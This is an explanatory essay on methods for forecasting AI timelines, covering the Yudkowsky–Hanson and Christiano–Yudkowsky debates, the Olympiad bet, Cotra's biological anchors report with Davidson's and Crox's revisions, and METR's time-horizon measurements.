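Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was wrong to extend his graphs well past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil's 2001 formula reaches that point in about 2047. Its doubling time shrinks from 11 months in 2023 to eight months in 2047, but Kurzweil fitted it to machines that people designed. The formula has no term for who does the designing, so its forecast doesn't change when machines take over the work.

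One commenter on *The Weak Inside View* defended extrapolating Moore's law. He pointed out that computers already did more of the work of designing each new generation of chips, and that this had kept the doubling time constant rather than shortening it because each generation was harder to design than the last. He added that people who tried to outguess Moore's law had generally done worse than people who trusted it. Yudkowsky replied that he understood this reasoning but didn't know how to take the argument further, since he was predicting a qualitative speed-up and the commenter was just extrapolating the trend.

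An example shows why Yudkowsky's argument gives a direction but no date. Suppose chip researchers are themselves programs running on the latest chips, so they think twice as fast each time chip speed doubles. The first doubling takes them 18 months.

| Thought needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for all later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 months | 4.5 months | ends within 3 years of the start |
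| 1.5 times as much | 13.5 months | 10 months | ends within 6 years of the start |
| Twice as much | 18 months | 18 months | continues at the same pace |

The first two rows ignore physical limits, which would eventually stop the process, and all three ignore the time it takes to build factories. In every row, the chips improve faster than they would if the researchers kept thinking at their original speed. But even a forecaster who is sure that machines will speed up the work can't say by how much without knowing how quickly the problems get harder. The commenter's constant doubling time is also possible.

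Yudkowsky therefore distinguished three situations. When engineers can predict every part of a system precisely, as with the first moon rocket, they can calculate a result that nobody has seen before. When there are many causally similar cases, he thought people should use the outside view. When something is new and its causes have changed, he recommended a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favor one side. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time would halve. He doubted that he could predict how long an AI would take to solve a new problem even if he understood its reasoning perfectly, because the time also depends on where the solutions lie.

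In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky called Moore's law "a red herring" and denied that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. His causal argument can't provide a date either, because it concerns what happens after machines take over the research and would be equally sound whether that happened in 2030 or 2130.

### The Lucas critique

A statistical regularity can fail when the policy or behaviour behind it changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. His example was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. It seemed to let governments reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the data came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped trying, in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect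 continuing inflation, and the old relation shifted.

Suppose that each percentage point of inflation above what people expect lowers unemployment by half a point. While people expect 2% inflation, a rise in inflation to 6% lowers unemployment by two points. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to its old level, but inflation is still 6%. A forecaster who relied on the old data would still predict low unemployment, because the data came from a period when expectations didn't change.

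Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) contrasts the Lucas critique with the outside view. On the outside view, forecasters should rely on curves they can measure directly, because people who reason from details they can't observe tend to fool themselves. The Lucas critique implies that they should rely on quantities that will stay stable when the minds doing the research become faster, larger or better designed. It is hard to do both, because Moore's law has been measured very well but may not continue if the researchers change. A theory of how thinking produces better chips might still hold, but nobody had measured its main quantities. Yudkowsky argued that almost any reasonable causal model would still predict a speed-up once AI did all the research.

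The Lucas critique is a stronger objection to extending Moore's law than to Hanson's forecast. Hanson's pattern already covered three changes in the causes of growth and described how large they were, so he wasn't assuming that one mode would continue after its causes changed. An economist who had seen three changes of policy shift the Phillips curve by about the same amount would have some reason to expect a similar shift from a fourth, and more reason if she knew why the three had been alike.

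*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a causal explanation of the same history. More ideas led to more output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people began to have fewer children as they became richer. This broke the loop, and the growth rate has been roughly constant since about 1900. If AI systems could replace human labour, including in research, extra output would pay for more AI systems and the loop would start again.

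On Hanson's account, each further doubling of the economy without a new growth mode makes the next mode look more overdue. But if the broken loop is the right explanation, growth will stay steady until something replaces human labour, however many doublings go by. The date of the speed-up would then depend on when AI can replace that labour, and economic history can't provide that date.

### Hanson's replies

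Hanson denied that he was comparing only surface features, because he had interpreted his pattern in terms of causes. *Outside View of Singularity* gives three: with each new growth mode, fewer human or animal generations passed in each doubling time, people shared information better, and their economies depended more on one another. Hanson used these causes to explain why the first group to adopt a new mode gained less of an advantage each time, and so why he doubted that one AI in a basement could take over the world. But they have no bearing on when the next mode will arrive.

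Hanson's 2000 paper comes closer to explaining the timing of transitions. A new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. In either case, transitions would come when the economy reached roughly predictable sizes. But Hanson didn't estimate the size that the next mode would need, so his dates still depended on counting past doublings.

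Hanson also had a causal explanation for the speed of the next mode. In the IEEE Spectrum article he argued that the next mode would probably come from machines that replace human labour, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. People could build such machines much faster than they can raise and train workers, and the machines would get cheaper as computing did. Faster growth would also fund more computer research. Hanson thought copying the human brain in software was the most likely way to get these machines within a century. He and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that machine intelligence would greatly speed up progress, but they disagreed, in part, about whether economic history could be used to estimate by how much.

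Hanson's other reply was about the concepts each of them used. In a comment on *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he said that the abstractions he relied on most came from the economics of growth. He developed the point in a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, which advises people to test a concept on known examples before trusting it. His main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that they fail to do this. He regarded vetting as a matter of degree, so an untested concept is still weak evidence.

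This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky, whose concepts for self-improving minds had no comparable record. But economists tested their concepts on economies run by people, and an economy of machines would be very different. Hanson accepted that a concept can be well vetted in one context and poorly vetted in another.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky added that people who take the outside view can still disagree. One LessWrong user had compared belief in a singularity with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. Hanson compared the singularity itself with the arrival of farming and industry, and concluded that another transition was perhaps overdue. Yudkowsky called such disputes "reference class tennis". To settle them, people have to argue about which cases have similar causes, which requires some inside-view reasoning.

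### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Yudkowsky had a similar argument in September 2021 with Paul Christiano, who expects AI to improve along fairly smooth trends. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, also took part, and the three published the transcript. Christiano argued that big jumps mostly happen in small fields, where few people are working and little money is at stake. By the time a technology matters to the economy, many people are improving it, and one new idea seldom changes the overall rate of progress much. He thought deep learning was already becoming an industry of this kind.

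Yudkowsky thought AGI would be more like the atomic bomb or the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He said world output is smooth because it adds up so many separate things. He therefore expected AI to have little effect on it until AI could bypass the human economy. He gave the example of a self-replicating artificial organism, where having 95% of the technology doesn't provide even 10% of the impact.

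Go was the best case available to them. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980 (a stone is the handicap that a stronger player gives a weaker one). In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and a later version was much stronger. Christiano first put that later version about six years ahead of the trend. He then recalculated with Elo ratings, which measure strength by results between players, and found that the later version was 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five.

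Christiano thought that extra computing power and inflated ratings explained part of the gap, but in the end he still put it at about ten years. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit after the fact to make the jump look smaller, and Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. Christiano at first said that DeepMind had beaten the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule, but later admitted that he had understated how much of the jump came before Lee Sedol's level. A decades-long trend had therefore failed by a wide margin in a small field, which is where Christiano's theory allows jumps.

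Christiano kept asking for a near-term prediction on which their views of AI would differ. This was hard to supply because a weak inside view gives few numbers and Yudkowsky expected the biggest differences close to AGI. Yudkowsky later suggested outcomes he thought were likelier on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling in four years or less at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until just before the end.

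### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question that would be settled by 2025: whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. The AI had to exist before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 and work within that contest's time limits.

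Christiano and Yudkowsky had not always used the same deadline. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while he himself had meant an AI built before that year's contest. Early in the conversation, Christiano had given a probability below 4%, before he looked at past problems and medal thresholds.

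*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports OpenAI's announcement on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

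Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence. If no AI had succeeded, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by log2(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being right, and one who had started at 10% should move to 18%. Going from even odds to 99% takes 6.6 bits, so he would need about seven independent results like this one, all in his favour.

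The bet's outcome probably provides less than one bit of evidence. Christiano pointed out that the bet compared two people's guesses after a few hours of thought, and that those guesses are only loosely connected to their theories of AI. One commenter suggested a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 instead of 2. Another commenter had put the chance of gold at 30%, purely on intuition, and would gain 0.9 bits over Yudkowsky by the same rule. Christiano had also warned in advance that the question was a poor test of trend extrapolation, because machine theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate.

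In 2022 he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. It might also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to 50%, a ratio of about 2.3.

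## Biological anchors: a model built from computing inputs

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her report is the best-known attempt to forecast the arrival of advanced AI from its causes. It is over 200 pages long, though the foundation describes it as informal, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Like Moravec, Cotra compared the computing power people can buy with an amount taken from biology. But she estimated the computing power needed to train an AI, while Moravec estimated only the amount needed to run one, and she gave a probability distribution instead of a single figure.

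Cotra's milestone is transformative AI, meaning a single trained model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. The research group Epoch AI explains in its summary of the report that Cotra asked when a project could first afford the computation to train such a model, which isn't quite the same as when someone will train it. The wording of the definition hardly affects the date. Epoch suspects that Cotra would have used the same biological estimates for a somewhat different milestone.

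### The computation needed

Cotra first asked how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she looked for ways to count the computation that went into "training" it. She found six ways, which she called biological anchors.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median number of operations | Weight |
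|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as the short horizon, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
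| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is far too low | none | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Her first estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27 operations. She raised it because engineers' designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because such a low figure implied a substantial chance that the AI systems of 2020 would already be transformative.

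The neural network anchors have most of the weight. In simplified form, they multiply three quantities:

training computation = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which is three or four words when reading. Cotra set the model's computation per subjective second equal to the brain's computation per second. She estimated the number of training data points from the size of the network, using measurements of how much data existing networks need.

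The middle quantity, the effective horizon length, is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence gets feedback after one sentence, but a model learning to run a company might have to work for months before it gets feedback. Cotra considered values from one subjective second to a billion and called this the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

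In order of size, the first three anchors have 30% of the weight, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 60%. The median of the combined distribution is therefore somewhere near 3 × 10^34.

Averaging the anchors makes sense if one of them is right and nobody knows which. A commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* pointed out that Bayesian reasoning combines two estimates of the same quantity differently. Suppose one anchor gives 10^32 and another 10^36, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging the two distributions gives a centre of 10^34 and a standard deviation of 2.8 orders of magnitude. Treating them as independent measurements of one number gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 1.4. Cotra's averaging is more cautious, which is reasonable because the anchors rest on rival ideas about how a mind learns.

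### The computation people can afford

Cotra then forecast the effective compute that the largest project could afford in each year from 2025 to 2100:

affordable effective compute = money spent × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms.

She expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She based that limit on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Every two to three years, better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

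Until the limits take effect, these rates come to 0.5, 0.4 and about 0.4 doublings a year. They add up to 1.3 doublings, so effective compute grows about 2.5-fold (2^1.3) each year. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Starting from there, effective compute growing at that rate reaches 3 × 10^34 operations after 29 years, in 2049.

The full model replaces this single threshold with the whole distribution. The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below the amount of computing affordable that year. This chance is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the near-term probabilities were too high because the model left out unforeseen obstacles such as regulation. She also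 thought the later probabilities were too low, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build a transformative model by then.

The causal part of this model is the chain from money to computation to a trained AI. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow only 1.7-fold a year, and each tenfold increase would take about four years instead of two and a half. The three growth rates are extrapolations, and none depends on the others. The estimate of how much compute is needed rests on an analogy, which nobody can check until someone has trained a transformative model.

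Cotra assumed fixed rates of improvement for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, so nearly all the width of her distribution comes from uncertainty about how much computation is needed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), objected that this made the model overconfident. If she had allowed for a range of rates, very early and very late dates would both have become more likely.

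### Davidson's feedback loop

AI that can write training code or help design chips would speed up the trends that Cotra had extrapolated as functions of time. In 2023 Davidson, who developed the semi-informative priors, built a model that includes this effect. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to use the AI for a task and could make the necessary changes within a year.

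Davidson measured progress by the share of tasks that AI can do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his central estimate, AI needs about 10^36 operations of effective compute, measured with 2022 algorithms, to do all of them. It needs about 10^32 to do 20% and 10^30 to do 1%. In his model, as effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, which speeds up the research. Once AI can do about 6% of all economic tasks, investors notice its value and spend much more.

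The model now calculates improvements in algorithms from research input instead of assuming they depend on the date. Each doubling of research input brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so if the input doubles in a year, algorithms become 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as efficient.

According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander dates Cotra's own median a year later than Epoch does. In the interactive version, which Epoch programmed, the default scenario reached full automation around 2040.

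The loop matters most near the end. At 2.5-fold growth, going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take ten years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander reports that Davidson expected about three years, with far more capable systems within another year. The loop also makes the model's date depend on when AI first becomes useful, which an extended trend line would not show. If AI needs the same 10^36 operations to do everything but becomes useful only shortly before that point, the date moves later because researchers get less help along the way.

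### The present approach, made cheaper

Yudkowsky had criticised Moravec for leaving out how knowledge reduces the computing power needed. Cotra included a term for better algorithms, but in the 2020 part of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* Yudkowsky argues that it describes the wrong kind of progress. In her model, the methods of 2020 need steadily less computing power. He expected people to build AGI with different methods, which would use computation in ways her calculation doesn't cover.

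The dialogue compares Cotra's estimate with an older proposal to create AI by simulating evolution. That would take an enormous amount of computation, and its main attraction was that nobody would need to understand how to design a mind. A character who speaks for Open Philanthropy replies that an estimate for simulated evolution was the best available in its day, as Cotra's is now. That may be true, but the older estimate would still have been far too high, because researchers later trained networks by gradient descent, which works out how to adjust each parameter instead of trying changes at random.

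The same character suggests that if the next big change in method comes around 2040, AGI must come later. Yudkowsky disagrees, arguing that even a modest improvement within deep learning would upset the calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. His example is a better kind of mixture-of-experts model, a network that uses only some of its parts for each input.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes, he agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard but still found the method useful for setting bounds. Epoch AI explains that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to get transformative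 AI, so the date when people can afford to do so is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive by any route.

If the report's date of 2052 is an upper bound, Yudkowsky's objection barely weakens it, since a method that needs less computation can only bring the milestone forward. But a central estimate would then have to be earlier than 2052, and the model provides no way to calculate how much earlier.

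Vanessa Kosoy doubted that it was even a bound, arguing in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that a brain-sized network trained with modern algorithms might not perform like a brain. If those algorithms stop improving beyond a certain size, the amount of computation needed "with 2020 algorithms" could be astronomical. Mark Xu agreed that each algorithm works well only over a limited range, but he thought new algorithms tend to take over where old ones stop, and that the rate at which they make computation more useful has been smooth enough to extrapolate. Kosoy asked why a smooth relation should persist across very different algorithms, and nobody in the discussion had a theory that explained it. Daniel Kokotajlo thought 10^35 operations would probably be enough with 2020 algorithms, and he reported that Cotra gave this a 50% chance.

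*A review of the Bio Anchors report* explains why such disagreements are hard to settle. A reader who thinks the brain has a lot of "special sauce" that today's algorithms lack can add as much computation to the requirement as she likes, and nothing else in the model gives her a reason to change her mind.

Carl Shulman, who had also defended Moravec's reliance on hardware, thought a forecast should include computation, human research effort and time, but should model computation most carefully. He pointed to evidence that can separate these causes, such as what happened to AI when researchers began to use graphics chips. Kosoy replied that research effort determines how fast algorithms improve, so a constant number of researchers could still produce a great deal of progress. Later data give both views some support. According to Epoch's figures, as Alexander reports them, the computation used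 in training grows 3.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms grows threefold. Computation contributes slightly more, but a forecaster who ignored algorithms would miss almost half of the growth.

### The parameter that Cotra studied least

The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised the report for resting an elaborate structure on a few assumptions. His main objection was that it amounted to assuming Moore's law would continue, because if computing power keeps growing for long enough, someone can eventually afford to meet even an absurdly high requirement. He added that Cotra based her forecast for algorithms on one paper about image recognition. Astral Codex Ten quotes her admission that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

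In the paper, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six leading image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it performed as well as AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The most recent needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate. She reasoned that many researchers had been working directly on this narrow, well-defined test, whereas nobody could yet work directly on the efficiency of a transformative model. She also expected such a model to need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She said some readers would reasonably choose a rate faster than the paper's instead.

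In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch, and Alexander used the comparison in his audit of Cotra's report. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, but had left out the growing length of training runs. Their big mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch's data showed 200%, or a tripling. In total, he says, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had assumed. Effective compute is an input, so this doesn't mean that AI became 10.7 times as capable each year.

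Alexander describes the whole distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Covering it takes 12 / log10(g) years at a yearly growth factor of g.

| Rate of growth | Yearly factor | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| The assumed rate, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Cotra's rates, with only algorithms corrected | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
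| Epoch's data | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The figure of 3.6 is probably a slip. In the same article, Alexander gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for the growth of physical computation alone. Cotra's stated doubling times give 2.5, Crox also puts the original version of Davidson's model at 2.5, and only that rate leads to a date near Cotra's median. The assumed growth was therefore further from Epoch's data than Alexander says. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for a little over half of the gap and physical computation for the rest.

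Much of that remaining gap concerns the future. Cotra had expected spending to rise rapidly up to 2025, and Alexander says in the comments that she predicted the size of that year's largest training run almost exactly. Her slower rate applies only after 2025. Crox doubted that the fast rate could last much beyond 2030, because each new generation of data centres would then cost companies hundreds of billions of dollars, so he slowed both trends in his central scenario. In the table's last row, the growth has to continue until 2032.

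### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, one of which was to put in Epoch's growth rates. That change alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, whereas Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox uses Epoch's numbers.

For the other change, Crox estimated how much AI could already do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used about 10^27 operations of effective compute. In Davidson's model, automating 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute than automating 1%. Starting from his estimate for 2024, Crox cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a factor of 5,000. This change alone moved the date to 2032, a larger shift than the change to the growth rates had produced. With both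 changes, the model gave late 2028.

The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. In the slowest scenario, 2024's systems could do 1% of research tasks, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, and progress in chips and algorithms slows sharply.

Epoch measured the growth rates, but the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox said was hard to ground in data. He cited tests in which AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours for a task. These tests show that AI was useful for research, but not what share of the work it could take over. He also warned that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would change the forecast substantially. With Epoch's data but without this estimate, the model should give a date in the mid-2030s.

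### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold yearly gain is less certain than the growth in physical computation, because researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly. They have to choose a task and measure how much less computation it takes than before, and the result depends heavily on the task. Alexander cites research in which the rate varied by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers had already found most of the savings, and hard ones.

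David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on Alexander's audit, noted that Hernandez and Brown's paper contained evidence of this. On tasks other than image recognition, they found halving times from 25 days to six months. These were mostly harder tasks, which researchers had tackled with transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. A 25-day halving time would mean a gain of about 25,000-fold in a year, so that trend can't last. But the range suggests that the 16-month halving time for image recognition was a slow case, and Cotra had assumed an even slower one of 24 to 42 months.

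The table shows how much the spread matters if physical computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Halving time | Yearly gain | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's slowest rate | 42 months | 1.2-fold | 19 |
| Crox's slow scenario | 21 months | 1.5-fold | 16 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 15 |
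| Epoch | 7.6 months | 3-fold | 12 |
| Crox's suggestion if reasoning models speed up progress | 3.6 months | 10-fold | 8 |

Crox's slow scenario addresses the criticism that Epoch's method counts savings on existing models as progress on new, larger ones. Some improvements, such as careful tuning, may help only the model they were made for. But transformers do better than older designs at large sizes and worse at small ones, so a comparison on small models would miss part of the gain.

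One of Alexander's readers asked whether progress on the hard tasks would slow too, once researchers had found the easy savings there. Alexander wasn't sure, but he thought the computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability would fall more slowly with time, while progress at the frontier might not slow, because the frontier keeps moving to new problems. The date depends on whether the path to AGI is more like reaching a fixed level of ability or more like progress at the frontier.

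Schneider-Joseph also found a problem with the starting point. Cotra assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, based on comparisons of other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He pointed out that nearly the same comparisons could have been made 20 years earlier or later with about the same result, however much algorithms had improved in between.

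At 30% a year, 20 years of progress is a factor of 190, or 2.3 orders of magnitude, which is not far outside Cotra's margin of error. At threefold a year, it is 9.5 orders of magnitude, far outside that margin. Correcting the rate therefore also gives more reason to doubt the starting point. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI with animals by number of neurons, which might avoid some of the problem. He thought the point important enough to repeat in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, where he asked whether everyone had missed it.

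### Does the audit vindicate the model?

Alexander thinks so, for the most part. AI did improve mainly through more computation and more efficient training, as Cotra assumed, and correcting two growth rates in her model produces a forecast that would have looked remarkably far-sighted in 2020. The reasoning models of 2024 improve their answers by computing for longer when they are used, but he did not count this as the change of method that Yudkowsky had predicted.

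Yudkowsky replied that they were exactly the kind of thing he had meant, and that he had discussed such methods privately in the 2010s but kept quiet publicly to avoid drawing attention to them. Outsiders can't check a prediction he withheld, but they can check his 2021 claim that Cotra's calculation would fail if the computation needed for a given level of performance halved faster than every two years. On Epoch's figures, it halved every seven or eight months, so he was right that faster progress in algorithms would invalidate her date. But the model needed only a new value for an existing term, which favours Karnofsky and Shulman's view that computation was worth measuring.

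Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned whether a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed Cotra's published date. He suspected that social pressure had partly influenced her answer, without any intent to deceive on her part, and that with a higher rate she might have chosen other values that kept the date respectable. Alexander thought this unlikely, because Cotra had found only one usable study and most of her other inputs turned out well. Ngo pointed out that when Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five reasons, and none was simply a faster rate for algorithms. The model therefore had other settings that a reasonable person could have changed in 2020. One of Alexander's readers had put his own values into Cotra's model and got a date around 2030.

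Alexander judges the original date wrong and the corrected one far-sighted by comparing both with what forecasters believed in early 2026. A reader objected that nobody can yet say Davidson's 2043 has failed. Alexander agreed that his verdict was a judgement call, but defended it by saying that the forecast had used a growth rate now known to be wrong. That is a good reason to reject the calculation, but the date could still be right if growth slows or the requirement is higher than Cotra thought.

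The audit tested the supply of effective compute but hardly tested the amount needed. METR's time horizons, which Alexander uses to judge the horizon anchors, don't fill this gap because they measure the length of task a model can complete, rather than the amount of data it needs before it gets feedback in training.

Effective compute is growing so fast that the anchors can be tested much sooner than Cotra expected. Starting from GPT-3 and growing 10.7-fold a year, it passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 around 2025. Crox's figure for o1 is about the same when converted to 2020 algorithms, and o1 did not transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did. At the same rate, effective compute would pass the short-horizon median in 2029, the medium-horizon median in 2031 and the long-horizon median in 2034. At Cotra's original rate, it would not have reached the long-horizon median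 until 2055. If growth continues and no transformative model has appeared by 2034, effective compute will have passed the medians of anchors to which Cotra gave 80% of the weight without producing such a model.

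## METR's time-horizon trend

Cotra and Davidson forecast the inputs to AI and then had to guess how much input their milestones would need. METR instead measures what AI models can already do and extrapolates the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method.

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. A computer can score the answers to all of them.

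Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks METR had no human times, so its researchers estimated the length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve and equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For the models in the paper it was four to six times shorter than h. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

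The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted by each model's release date. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's score together. As a kind of backtest, they also fitted a trend only to models from 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, and it agreed with the trend since 2019.

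A horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates. At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at two hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

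### The doubling time depends on the window

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and the sixth dates from after a correction in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
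| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

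The doubling time depends on which models the line goes through.

| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The rows differ because recent progress has been faster. The columns differ because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. (The first row hardly changes, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.)

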